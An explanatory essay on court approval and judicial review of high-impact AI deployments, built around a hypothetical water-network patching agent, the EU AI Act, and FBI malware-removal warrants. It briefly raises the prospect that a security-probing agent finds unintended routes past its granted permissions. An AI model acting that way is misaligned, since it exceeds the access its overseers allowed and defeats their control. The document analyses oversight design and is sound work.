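# Court approval and judicial review of high-impact AI deployments, and what courts can verify about technical systems

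## What judicial review of an AI deployment means

Judicial review is a court proceeding in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. More and more of the decisions that reach judges this way have a computer system behind them. In the United States, as Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts, the tax authority uses algorithms to pick taxpayers for audit and the Social Security Administration uses them to help evaluate benefit claims. (American writers also use "judicial review" for the power of courts to strike down legislation, which is a different matter.)

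Courts have means of control besides review. A law may require prior authorisation, which means that a judge or an independent body must allow a use before it begins. A judge may also grant an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it can be penalised for contempt of court. All these powers matter most for high-impact deployments, where an AI system's error or misuse could cause serious, widespread or irreversible harm.

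### An AI agent in a water network

In a hypothetical case, a national agency wants an AI agent to find and patch security flaws in the control networks of water utilities, the computers that run pumps, open valves and set chlorine doses. A private developer supplies the model, keeps it on its own servers and updates it from time to time. Some utilities have agreed to the plan and others have not replied. The agency has tested the agent on a replica of one utility's network. It now wants the agent to install patches without a person approving each one, because attackers can exploit a new flaw within days. A bad patch could stop a pump or upset the chlorine dosing, and anyone who stole the agent's access could reach many utilities at once.

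An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, choosing its own steps towards a goal. The model only turns input into output, usually text into text. An ordinary program around it has a list of tools, which are commands such as "scan this address" or "install this update". When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program carries out the command and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit its operators set.

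To access a pump controller, the agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key, as well as a tool, and the network's firewalls must allow traffic from the agent's server. Administrators grant these permissions in advance, much as they would for a human contractor. The agent can then log in at any hour with nobody at a keyboard, which is what automated access means. An outsider can read the permissions because they exist as settings. They limit what the agent can do by the intended route, but an agent built to look for security flaws may find an unintended route.

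The programmer of a conventional program specifies in advance what should happen in each case. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter for American judges, gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of such if-then calculation and contrasts it with AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that improved by adjusting its internal weights as it played. An agent's instructions may be a single sentence, such as "Find outdated software on this network and fix it." Its second step depends on what its first scan finds, so it will issue different sequences of commands at two utilities with different equipment. The sequence may also differ between two runs on the same network, because developers commonly have a model select among likely outputs with some randomness. Nobody, including the developer, can give a judge a list of the commands that the agent will issue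 next month.

A neural network is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which are set by training and determine what the network does. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. A large model has billions of weights. Any tendency it has to follow a rule such as "do not stop a pump while the reservoir is low" is spread across many of them rather than written out on any one line.

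An AI product can behave differently when its weights change, even if its name stays the same. Baker and Hobart warn judges that for many AI applications the algorithm in use today will differ from tomorrow's, and they cite accounts that Google adjusts its search algorithms 500 to 600 times a year. A judge who approves the water agent therefore approves one version of it, and the approval may or may not still hold after the developer's next update.

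### Three ways for a court to act

Under prior authorisation, the body that wants to use the system must first apply to a judge. The search warrant is the familiar model. In the US federal courts, a law enforcement officer or a prosecutor applies to a magistrate judge, normally without telling the person concerned, so nobody argues the other side. The applicant bears the burden of proof and must support the request under oath, but need only show "probable cause". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means a fair probability, which is more than reasonable suspicion but less than proof that something is more likely true than false. If the applicant shows probable cause, the judge "must issue the warrant" under the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, which leaves little room to refuse merely because the search seems unwise.

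The European Union requires prior authorisation for police use of real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Its AI Act generally prohibits this use, with three narrow exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum examines in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Even within an exception, Article 5(3) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires police to submit a reasoned request to a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act.

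If a judge refuses approval, the use normally never begins, and it also can't begin while the judge is deciding. For the water agency, that wait would leave known flaws unpatched. An emergency route like the European one would also suit the agency less well than it suits the police, who can undo much of their use by deleting a face match. A patch installed in a pump controller on the first day will have already changed how the pump runs by the time a judge rules, and removing it carries its own risks.

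In review after use, a court examines a deployment that has already begun or ended, and someone affected by the deployment has to bring the case. Katyal describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, whose funding under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began to use a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. She argued that the state had denied her due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The court agreed, though only after her funding had been cut, because the contractor had disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor a reason for her particular result. The judge could reach that conclusion without knowing how the algorithm worked, because the missing explanation was itself the legal defect.

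England and Wales have a dedicated procedure for such claims. The claimant needs "standing", which usually means being an affected individual or an organisation with sufficient interest in the issue, according to the legal charity Public Law Project (2019). The claimant must then get the court's permission for a full hearing. *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (Brasted, Marlow and colleagues, 2025) explains that this requirement keeps weak claims from hampering government. The defendant is the public body, not the official who took the decision. Anyone the claim directly affects must also receive notice of it as an "interested party", according to *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). In the water case, that could include the developer if the claim threatened its contract.

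The claimant bears the burden of proving that the public body's conduct was unlawful. Evidence is nearly always in writing, and judges allow oral evidence only in exceptional cases. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary explains that if the judge cannot resolve a conflict in the written evidence, the court treats the disputed fact as unproved, which counts against whoever had to prove it. If a town blames the agent for a failed pump and has only its own account to set against the agency's, it may lose on that point without any finding that the agency was right.

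If the claim fails, the deployment carries on. When a claimant challenged a new framework for inspections by Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, Mr Justice Saini refused permission on all six grounds, and the framework came into force on 10 November 2025, according to a case note on Lexis+. If the claim succeeds, the judge can quash the decision, prohibit a planned action, compel the body to act, or declare what the law is, though nobody can enforce a declaration. The judge may also decline to grant any remedy. In cases begun since July 2022, the judge can also delay the date on which a quashing order takes effect. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cites a case against Kent County Council in which the court explained that this power exists because stopping some unlawful conduct immediately would cause real harm. A judge might use it to let the water agent keep patching while the agency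 retook its decision.

An injunction is an order that a party seeks within a case, which can be a judicial review or an ordinary civil suit. The person who fears harm seeks it against whoever runs the deployment, public or private, and again bears the burden. A judge can grant an interim injunction before deciding who is right. If the judge refuses, the deployment goes ahead in the meantime, although the claimant may still win. In the Ofsted case, Mr Justice Saini said he would have refused interim relief even if he had granted permission, because the balance of convenience, which weighs the harm from acting against the harm from waiting, did not support it. American courts have a related power over federal agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a reviewing court may postpone an agency's action while the case runs, "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury".

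The same gap in the evidence can therefore count against different people. Suppose nobody knows whether the water agent behaves safely on an old make of pump controller. An agency that needs prior authorisation has to persuade the judge despite that gap. A resident who wants the agent stopped has to do the same, usually with less information than the agency has. This is an argument for prior authorisation where the technical facts are hard to obtain, but it is weaker in a warrant-style hearing, where the threshold is low and the judge hears only the applicant.

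### Public bodies and companies

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's page *Judicial review* describes judicial review in the strict sense as a challenge to the way a public body reached a decision, not to whether the conclusion was right. The court will not substitute its own decision, and the body can often make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. For example, a resident might win by showing that the water agency had ignored a legal duty to consult the utilities, but the agency could then consult the utilities and deploy the same agent.

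In a civil suit against a company, the claimant must point to a legal wrong, such as a breach of contract or negligence, and can ask for money as compensation. In judicial review, a court can award money only alongside another remedy, and only if the claimant has a separate legal basis for it. A utility whose pumps failed after a bad patch would bring a civil suit. The claims that several parties brought against AI developers in 2026 are also suits against companies.

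Ownership alone does not determine whether public or private law applies. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for British civil servants, points out that private bodies come under public law when they carry out public functions. Private law governs a department's contract for computer equipment, but the decision to put that contract out to tender may well be open to review. The agency's decision to deploy the water agent would thus be a natural subject for review, unlike its dispute with the developer over a faulty update. If a privately owned utility bought the same agent, a court would have to consider how far the utility was performing a public function. Katyal argues that private companies often escape statutory and constitutional duties that bind government. If she is right, residents' legal protection could depend on whether a public agency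 or a private company bought the agent, even where the software and the danger are identical.

American law also limits when courts can review a deployment. Unless a statute provides for review of a particular step, the U.S. Code allows review only of "final" agency action, and courts generally cannot review a preliminary step until they review the final one. An agency still running trials on a replica network could argue that it had not yet taken any reviewable action.

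### Four kinds of technical claim

Whichever route a case takes, the parties will make claims about the technology. Baker and Hobart advise courts to examine each AI system and its actual use instead of relying on precedent alone, and they say judges do not need to be coders to ask good questions. Some kinds of claims are much easier to check than others, so it helps to know which kind a party is making.

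Some claims concern how the system is built, such as that the agent has no command for changing the chlorine dose or that it runs on a particular version of the model. An expert with access to the code and settings can check the list of commands directly. An expert can also compare two copies of the model's weights to establish whether they are identical, but reading those billions of numbers does not reveal how the agent will treat an unfamiliar pump.

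Other claims concern how the agent behaved in tests. If the agency reports that the agent patched the replica network 200 times without stopping a pump, someone else can repeat the trial if they have the same version and set-up. A good result is evidence about the replica, but more runs on it will not establish how far that result carries over to a utility with thirty-year-old controllers.

Courts are most familiar with claims about what the system did in use, because these are claims about past events. The main evidence is the log, a time-stamped record of what a system received, produced and did. Bankova and Dimitrov (2026), in *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*, describe a Sofia case in which a bank customer had lost money to phishing. The judge used log files, authorisation data and a technical expert's account to trace the customer's actions in order across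 several devices. Bulgaria's Constitutional Court was stricter in an election dispute where experts analysed data from 1,768 polling stations. It accepted only official data that it could verify, and did not accept fragments of machine memory without the matching paperwork. A log from the water agent would face similar questions about who kept it, whether it is complete and whether anyone could have altered it.

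At the hearing, nobody can check claims about what the system will do in future, such as a promise that the agent will not interrupt anyone's water supply. A judge can only infer the answer from the agent's construction, tests and record, and the inference weakens each time the developer changes the weights or the agency adds a tool or another utility. Prior authorisation and injunctions depend heavily on such predictions, whereas review after use can often rest on what has already happened. A claim can be easier to check if it describes a current setting instead of predicting the model's behaviour. For example, an expert can inspect today whether the agent's account has no permission to stop a pump, whereas "the agent will not stop a pump" is a prediction.

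## Deciding whether a judge should act before use, after use or not at all

The choice between prior authorisation and review after use resembles an older one in accident law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety rules, which apply before anyone is harmed, with liability, the threat of paying compensation afterwards. Four factors largely determine which is preferable: what the authorities and the private parties each know about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

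Liability leaves precautions to whoever creates the risk. This works well if that person understands the risk best and expects to pay for the harm. But a company with assets of $10 million loses the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $1 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger one. The threat is also weaker if victims cannot tell who harmed them. If only one victim in four sues, the company can expect to pay for about a quarter of the harm it does. Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless people alike.

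In the 1983 working-paper version of the article, Shavell concluded that the law should leave typical accidents mainly to liability but directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. The case for acting beforehand is even stronger when the alternative is judicial review, which deters carelessness less than full liability would because public bodies that lose seldom have to pay damages.

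How easily an outcome can be reversed also matters. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider this when deciding whether to add a use to the list of high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, the Commission may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether people can opt out and whether they know much less than the organisation using the system.

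Review after use also depends on someone bringing a case. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that searches purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications for evidence of crimes. A government could use it to investigate political opponents but not allies. The opponents would find selective prosecution very hard to prove, and the allies would have no reason to go to court.

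### Applying the factors to the water agent

The developer knows most about the model, the agency knows how it performed on the replica network, and each utility's engineers know their own pumps. A judge starts with less knowledge than any of them, which is a reason to leave the decision to them and hold them responsible for the results. But none of them knows how the agent will behave on an untested make of controller, which reduces their advantage over the judge.

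The other factors mostly favour acting beforehand. If the agent repeated one wrong chlorine setting at 50 utilities, the harm could exceed what the developer and its insurer could pay. The agency could pay more, but it would use taxpayers' money, so a large payment would not hurt the officials who chose the deployment the way it would hurt a company's owners. Residents who fell ill might never connect their illness to a software patch. If they did, the agency could blame the developer's update, and the developer could blame the utility's old equipment. A hearing before the deployment would cost little compared with an accident on that scale, although a hearing before every command would be very expensive.

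These factors apply more to some of the agent's actions than to others. Trials on the replica expose no resident to danger and need no judge. A scan for outdated software can crash fragile equipment but normally changes nothing, so review after use is probably enough at utilities that have agreed to the scan. The case for prior authorisation is strongest where the agent, without a person checking, installs patches on equipment that controls pumps or dosing. Access to a utility's computers without its agreement is a separate question, which judges already handle through warrants.

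A judge could approve the deployment in advance without barring injured residents from suing later, so the developer and the agency would still have a reason to take care after the hearing.

### What a judge would approve

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day across all the utilities and a judge spends 15 minutes on each. Reviewing them would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 400 judges working six hours each. The judges could not save time by approving a whole repair at once, because nobody can list its steps in advance. A repair with 40 steps would take ten hours of a judge's time.

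If only ten of the 10,000 actions changed a pump or dosing controller, a judge could consider those ten in two and a half hours, but they would first have to be separated from the rest. An ordinary program can do this if the rule refers to a permission, such as permission to write to a pump controller. It could not do so reliably if the rule referred to "dangerous actions", because it would have to predict which actions were dangerous.

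A judge can also approve something larger than an action.

| What the judge approves | What the judge examines | When a new application is due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | One job in one place, such as patching a named controller | For the next job | Delay, if jobs are frequent |
| A programme | Written rules for many future jobs | When the approval expires or a job falls outside the rules | The judge never sees most of the jobs |
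| A model version | Tests of one set of weights with particular tools | When the weights or tools change | Frequent updates |
| A class of uses | A type of job, whichever system does it | For a different type of job | Little evidence about any one system |

Surveillance courts already approve programmes. Approving a specific model version would match the test evidence most closely, but that version may not last long. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes with an announcement and sometimes as the equivalent of a bug fix. If each update needed approval, a judge would face about 50 applications a year for one agent. If testing a version took a month, the developer would have replaced it several times before the hearing. The agency could insist on keeping one version,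 but would then miss the developer's improvements.

Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model, including its research practices, internal processes and approach to security. A judge could ask how the water agent's developer tests an update before releasing it. This would mean fewer hearings, but a well-run developer can still supply a model that is unsuitable for old pump controllers.

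A judge could instead approve a programme for one model version and list the changes that need no new application. O'Keefe suggests such a list for approvals by Congress. The list would allow changes that maintain core functions, improve the user interface or strengthen cybersecurity, and forbid adapting the software to riskier uses. For an AI agent, the list should treat changes to weights separately from changes to ordinary software, because a developer might honestly describe new weights as a security fix even though they alter how the agent handles a pump.

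### The EU's rules for remote biometric identification

The EU AI Act requires approval for each operation that uses remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Real-time systems do this live, while "post" systems use existing material, such as CCTV recordings (Verfassungsblog, *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, 2024).

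Police can use a real-time system in a public place only if their country has a law that allows it. Article 5(5) lets each member state permit all, some or none of the exceptional uses, so a request that succeeds in one country could have no legal basis in another. The national law must set out how police apply, how the authorities supervise them, and which purposes and crimes qualify. The state must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them, and may make them stricter than the Act.

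Osborne Clarke's text of Article 5 gives three permitted aims:

- finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. Before using it, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in urgent cases they may register it shortly after they start.

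Under Article 5(3), police must show the judge or independent authority "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary for a permitted aim and proportionate to it. The judge or authority must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if police did not use the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. They must also limit the use to the time, area and people strictly necessary. A request to look for an abducted child at one railway station for twelve hours would fit these conditions far better than a request to search a whole city for a month.

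Police who start using the system without authorisation and apply within 24 hours must justify the urgency. Under Recital 35 of the EU AI Act, the situation must have made it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first. Even in urgent cases, nobody may take a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on a match from the system.

Under Articles 5(4) to 5(7), the national market surveillance authority and data protection authority must be notified of each use. Both report every year to the Commission, including how many requests judges or independent authorities decided and with what result. The Commission publishes an annual report from the combined data, which could show whether judges or independent authorities ever refuse requests.

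The test in Article 5(3) mostly concerns whether police need the system and how widely they may use it. It does not specifically require proof of the system's error rate, although an authority could consider false matches when weighing the effects on people's rights. If a legislature copied this test for the water agent, a judge would ask whether the pumps needed patching and how long the agent needed access, but might never ask whether the agent patches pumps reliably. A law for AI agents would need to add that question, because most of the danger comes from unreliable patching.

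The rule for recordings is looser. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". They do not have to show an emergency to apply afterwards. Either a judge or an administrative authority can decide, if the decision is binding and a court can review it. Police need no authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

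The two rules also start at different times. Article 5's rules for real-time use have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Article 26's rule on recordings. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A system already in service by 2 December 2027 generally falls outside the rule on recordings until someone significantly changes its design, but public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use such a system to search recordings until then without following the 48-hour rule, unless national law required authorisation.

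### Agencies and legislatures instead of judges

A legislature could let a specialist agency decide whether to license a deployment and leave courts to hear challenges to that decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American licensing models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory research, clinical trials, review and monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it.

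Mark and Scher apply these models separately to training an AI model, releasing its weights and giving customers online access to it. Separate licences would also suit the water agent, with one for the model version and another for its installation at each utility. A specialist agency could employ engineers and compare many applications, so it would have more of the relevant knowledge than a judge who sees one case.

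For high-risk AI systems in general, the EU AI Act relies on the provider instead of a judge, so the company that wants to sell the system does much of the checking. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it into service, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

Ball proposes private certification as another alternative. The government would authorise several competing private bodies, and developers that chose to submit to one would gain protection from civil liability when customers misuse their models. This gives up some of the deterrence that Shavell associates with liability, so the certifier would have to catch risks that the fear of lawsuits might otherwise prevent. The proposal also mainly covers software development, so a certificate for the water agent's developer would not establish that the agency had chosen the right utilities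 or given the agent the right permissions.

In an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe argues that Congress itself should approve the government uses of AI that are most open to abuse. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations as candidates. Congress would prohibit AI in these "Protected Use Cases" unless it had passed a law allowing the particular deployment. Federal employees who wilfully broke the rule, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

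The President would send Congress a proposal describing the models, safeguards, test results, and permitted users and purposes. Congress could amend it, add an expiry date or require regular reports before voting on it as ordinary legislation. Testing and development would need no separate approval, because otherwise agencies would have no evidence to submit. The requirement would also exempt narrow AI systems, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale.

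The argument for involving Congress is that replacing human staff with AI could remove a restraint on government. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders and may fear prosecution, whereas a few obedient AI systems could do the work of whole departments. The design of those systems might then matter as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate already has to confirm. Members of Congress could also reject a system for reasons not written into any rule, which a judge applying a statutory test would have less freedom to do.

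An obvious objection to O'Keefe's scheme is that Congress is often deadlocked and has little technical expertise. O'Keefe proposes a new research office with its own AI specialists, divided between majority and minority staff, and argues that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. The office would help with expertise but not with deadlock. Because deployment is prohibited by default, a Congress that never voted would in effect refuse it without giving a reason. That may be acceptable for a system that selects people for prosecution, but it would be much harder to defend for one that repairs water controls. O'Keefe would leave many agencies outside the scheme.

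### Limits in American law

Congress could not simply tell federal judges to certify AI systems as safe. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between parties with something at stake. Federal courts therefore do not give advisory opinions, and a resident who objects to the water agent must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, not just a general worry about AI.

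An agency that seeks approval before anyone has objected has no opponent in court. Judges do issue warrants after hearing only one side, but a warrant concerns a particular search, and the person searched may be able to contest it later. An application to use the agent at a named utility, under a test set by Congress, would resemble a warrant application, but a request for a ruling that the agent is generally safe would be much more like a request for advice. Article III does not apply to state courts, so a state could have more room to experiment.

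Freedom of speech also limits approval schemes. A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops someone from speaking until the government allows it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* from publishing classified military research because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a lower court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

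A licensing scheme faces a slightly less strict test. Mark and Scher explain that it needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. That rule reverses the usual burden in prior authorisation, so if a court treated the release of a model as protected speech, gaps in the technical evidence would count against the government instead of the developer.

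Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection reaches. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people create with a model, but not weights, which instruct a machine. Speech is hard to separate from action here because a language model produces text even when a program turns that text into an action. Still, a command that changes a pump has a direct physical effect, so a speech claim against restricting such commands would probably be much weaker than one against a ban on publishing the model. It would be weaker still if Congress were restricting a federal agency's own conduct.

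A licensing agency would also need a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher found no existing agency with power to license AI models in general. They also doubt that a president could supply that power through the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for defence. A president can order federal agencies to follow a review process for their own AI systems, but a later president can cancel the order. No president can give federal courts a new kind of case to hear.

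### Whether prior approval is too slow

If a judge takes a week to decide, the water network's known flaws stay open to attackers for that week. Licensing may take longer if the agency first has to write its rules. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second White House review up to 90 more. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule, and a developer that updated its model's weights every week could produce 34 new versions in those 240 days.

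Congress can shorten this process by exempting an agency from White House review or public comment. Agencies can also omit public comment when they have good cause. A federal appeals court accepted that the government had good cause when it adopted rules on revoking pilots' certificates in 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks. These delays apply to writing rules, and once the rules exist, an agency can decide an individual application much faster.

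The risk of waiting for a judge depends on whether the judge approves a whole programme or each patch. If a hearing takes five days, approving a programme delays only the first patch under its rules, while approving patches separately delays each one by five days. Suppose the chance of a serious attack through a known flaw is 0.2 per cent a day. Waiting five days then carries a risk of about 1 per cent. If a failure by the agent would do as much harm as the attack, the wait is worthwhile only if the hearing reduces the chance of such a failure by more than one percentage point. These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but a judge can ask for evidence on both risks. The agency could show how quickly attackers have exploited similar flaws, and the utilities could show how often patches have failed on similar controllers.

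Speed is also a reason for prior approval. O'Keefe argues that approval beforehand will be at least as important as review afterwards, because AI can act so quickly and on such a large scale. If an agent sent a faulty patch to 50 utilities within an hour, it would finish before a court could hear even an urgent application to stop it.

In an emergency, a law could let the agency take steps without prior approval if its engineers can quickly reverse them, such as disconnecting a threatened controller from the internet while staff run the pump by hand. The agency would still need a judge's approval before installing the patch. The law would also need a strict definition of an emergency, like the one in Recital 35. If the mere possibility of an attack within days were enough, almost every patch would qualify and the agency would rarely have to apply first.

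## Warrants for automated access to other people's computers

A water utility that had not agreed to the agency's plan could object that the agency had no right to enter its computers. American investigators face a similar problem when they want to remove malware from computers whose owners do not know it is there. They get a search warrant, and a single warrant can allow the FBI to send commands to thousands of privately owned computers across the country. Such warrants are probably the closest existing practice to court approval of automated access to critical systems.

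### One judge for many computers

Before December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. If a suspect had hidden a computer's location, investigators could not easily tell which court to ask (Congressional Research Service, 2016). If malware had spread across dozens of districts, no single judge could normally authorise searches of all the infected computers. Lerner's *A Warrant to Hack* recounts that a magistrate judge refused an FBI request for a remote search in 2013, partly because nobody knew where the computer was. The Justice Department proposed changing the rule five months later, and the change took effect on 1 December 2016, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

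Rule 41(b)(6) of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* now lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches inside or outside the judge's district. Paragraph (A) covers computers whose location someone has concealed by technical means. Paragraph (B), which the FBI uses to remove malware, covers "protected computers" that someone has damaged without authorisation. It applies only when investigators are looking into a crime of computer damage and the computers are in five or more districts.

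A protected computer is one used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and the FBI counts any device connected to the internet. Damage means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system, so malware damages a computer even if the owner notices nothing wrong.

A computer with a known flaw but no intruder does not seem damaged in this sense. The water agency wants to patch flaws before attackers use them, so paragraph (B) would not help it at a utility that nobody had yet attacked. The agency would also need a law enforcement partner with a crime to investigate.

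### The PlugX operation

PlugX is malware that lets hackers explore, copy and delete files on Windows computers. In December 2024, an FBI investigator asked a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania for a ninth warrant to remove a version of PlugX that the FBI attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese government. The investigator's sworn written statement, *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, describes the plan.

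An infected computer regularly contacted a server whose address the hackers had built into the malware, and waited for commands. A French law enforcement agency had gained access to that server. Through it, the FBI could send commands of its own to any infected computer that made contact. It would first ask for the computer's internet address, to pick out those in the United States, and then tell PlugX to delete itself. The hackers had built this function into the malware, and the affidavit lists its five steps:

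1. delete the files that PlugX had created
2. delete the settings that started PlugX whenever Windows started
3. create a temporary script
4. stop PlugX
5. run the script, which would delete PlugX, its folder and then the script itself.

The investigator swore that the FBI had tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate functions or files, or transmit any file contents. The FBI wanted to repeat the two commands for 14 days, at any hour, because it could reach a computer only when the malware made contact. It also asked to delay notice to owners until 11 January 2025, so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and alter the malware. It would then ask internet service providers to tell their customers and publish a notice on its website.

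A judge had issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, so by December the FBI could also report on the operation's progress. The investigator wrote that the FBI had sent the command to thousands of internet addresses, "with a consistent rate of disinfection", and that many computers were still infected. The affidavit gives no count of failed deletions and mentions no complaints. Few were likely, since an owner who had received no notice had no reason to connect a fault with the FBI.

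The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Since September 2023, 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many infected computers the FBI missed. A more serious limit is that none of the five steps cleans the USB sticks through which PlugX spreads, so a computer could become infected again.

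After carrying out a warrant, officers must send it back to the judge with an inventory of what they seized, a step called the return. In December 2023, the FBI sought a warrant to remove malware from hundreds of home and office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had linked the routers into a network called the KV botnet to disguise its attacks on American infrastructure. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* and the attached warrant, Magistrate Judge Christina Bryan approved the operation on 6 December. She gave the FBI until 20 December to carry it out and until 2 February 2024 to notify owners, and ordered it to return the warrant and inventory promptly. An inventory lists what officers took, but does not have to report whether the devices still worked.

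### What a judge could check and what rested on an oath

The judge in the PlugX case could check whether the application met the legal requirements by reading it, but could not check its technical claims the same way, because the judge had no copy of the malware and no expert to examine one.

| Subject | What the judge could check by reading | What rested on the investigator's oath |
|---|---|---|
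| Legal basis | Whether the facts described met the rule's definitions | That PlugX was on computers in more than five districts |
| Devices | Whether the warrant covered only infected US computers | That the method would select only those computers |
| Command | Whether all five steps served to remove PlugX | That the command did these five things and nothing else |
| Side effects | Whether the investigator reported a test | How the FBI ran the test and what it found |
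| Duration and notice | The 14 days and the date for notice | That early publicity would help the hackers |

The affidavit still has weak points. The investigator stated that the command would affect only computers in the United States, but conceded in a footnote that an internet address reveals a computer's location only "within limits". The FBI also cannot have tested the command on every combination of Windows and other software among thousands of computers, so its statement about side effects on all of them must be partly an inference from the combinations it did test.

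A judge can question the investigator under oath before signing the warrant, and could ask which versions of Windows the FBI had tested. But an oath protects better against lies than against honest mistakes. An investigator who sincerely believes a command is harmless commits no crime if it crashes an unusual machine.

The judge had more to examine in an earlier operation. In 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, to install web shells, small pieces of code for controlling a server remotely. Lowery and McIntyre's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) made public the affidavit behind the FBI's response. The application identified each web shell by its location on a particular server and included a sample of the command that would delete it. The command was a single line naming one file, so an independent programmer could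 have told the judge what it was meant to do.

The FBI had tested that command on its own server without affecting other files, and had briefed an outside expert. But the affidavit does not include the expert's opinion, so the judge had only the FBI's account of the test.

In the KV botnet case, the investigator claimed "extensive testing" on every type of Cisco and NetGear router that the FBI had found in the network. The affidavit also disclosed that an owner could restart the router to undo the FBI's block on the malware's communications, which was meant to prevent reinfection. In another application for the same operation, the FBI acknowledged that a restarted router would again be open to infection. Anyone with the same model of router could check a claim like this, but it would be much harder to check that a command never harms any Windows computer.

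The description of the targets also became less specific between 2021 and 2024. The Exchange warrant listed the web shells one by one. The PlugX warrant described a method for finding infected computers and applied to whichever ones made contact, so the judge approved a rule for choosing devices. In this respect, approving the PlugX warrant resembled approving a whole programme.

### From deleting malware to changing settings

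The Exchange operation removed hundreds of web shells but left the underlying flaws unpatched, and the Justice Department warned owners that other malware might remain. Later operations did more to keep attackers out. In the KV botnet case, the FBI described its steps to prevent reinfection as part of "seizing" the routers from the hackers.

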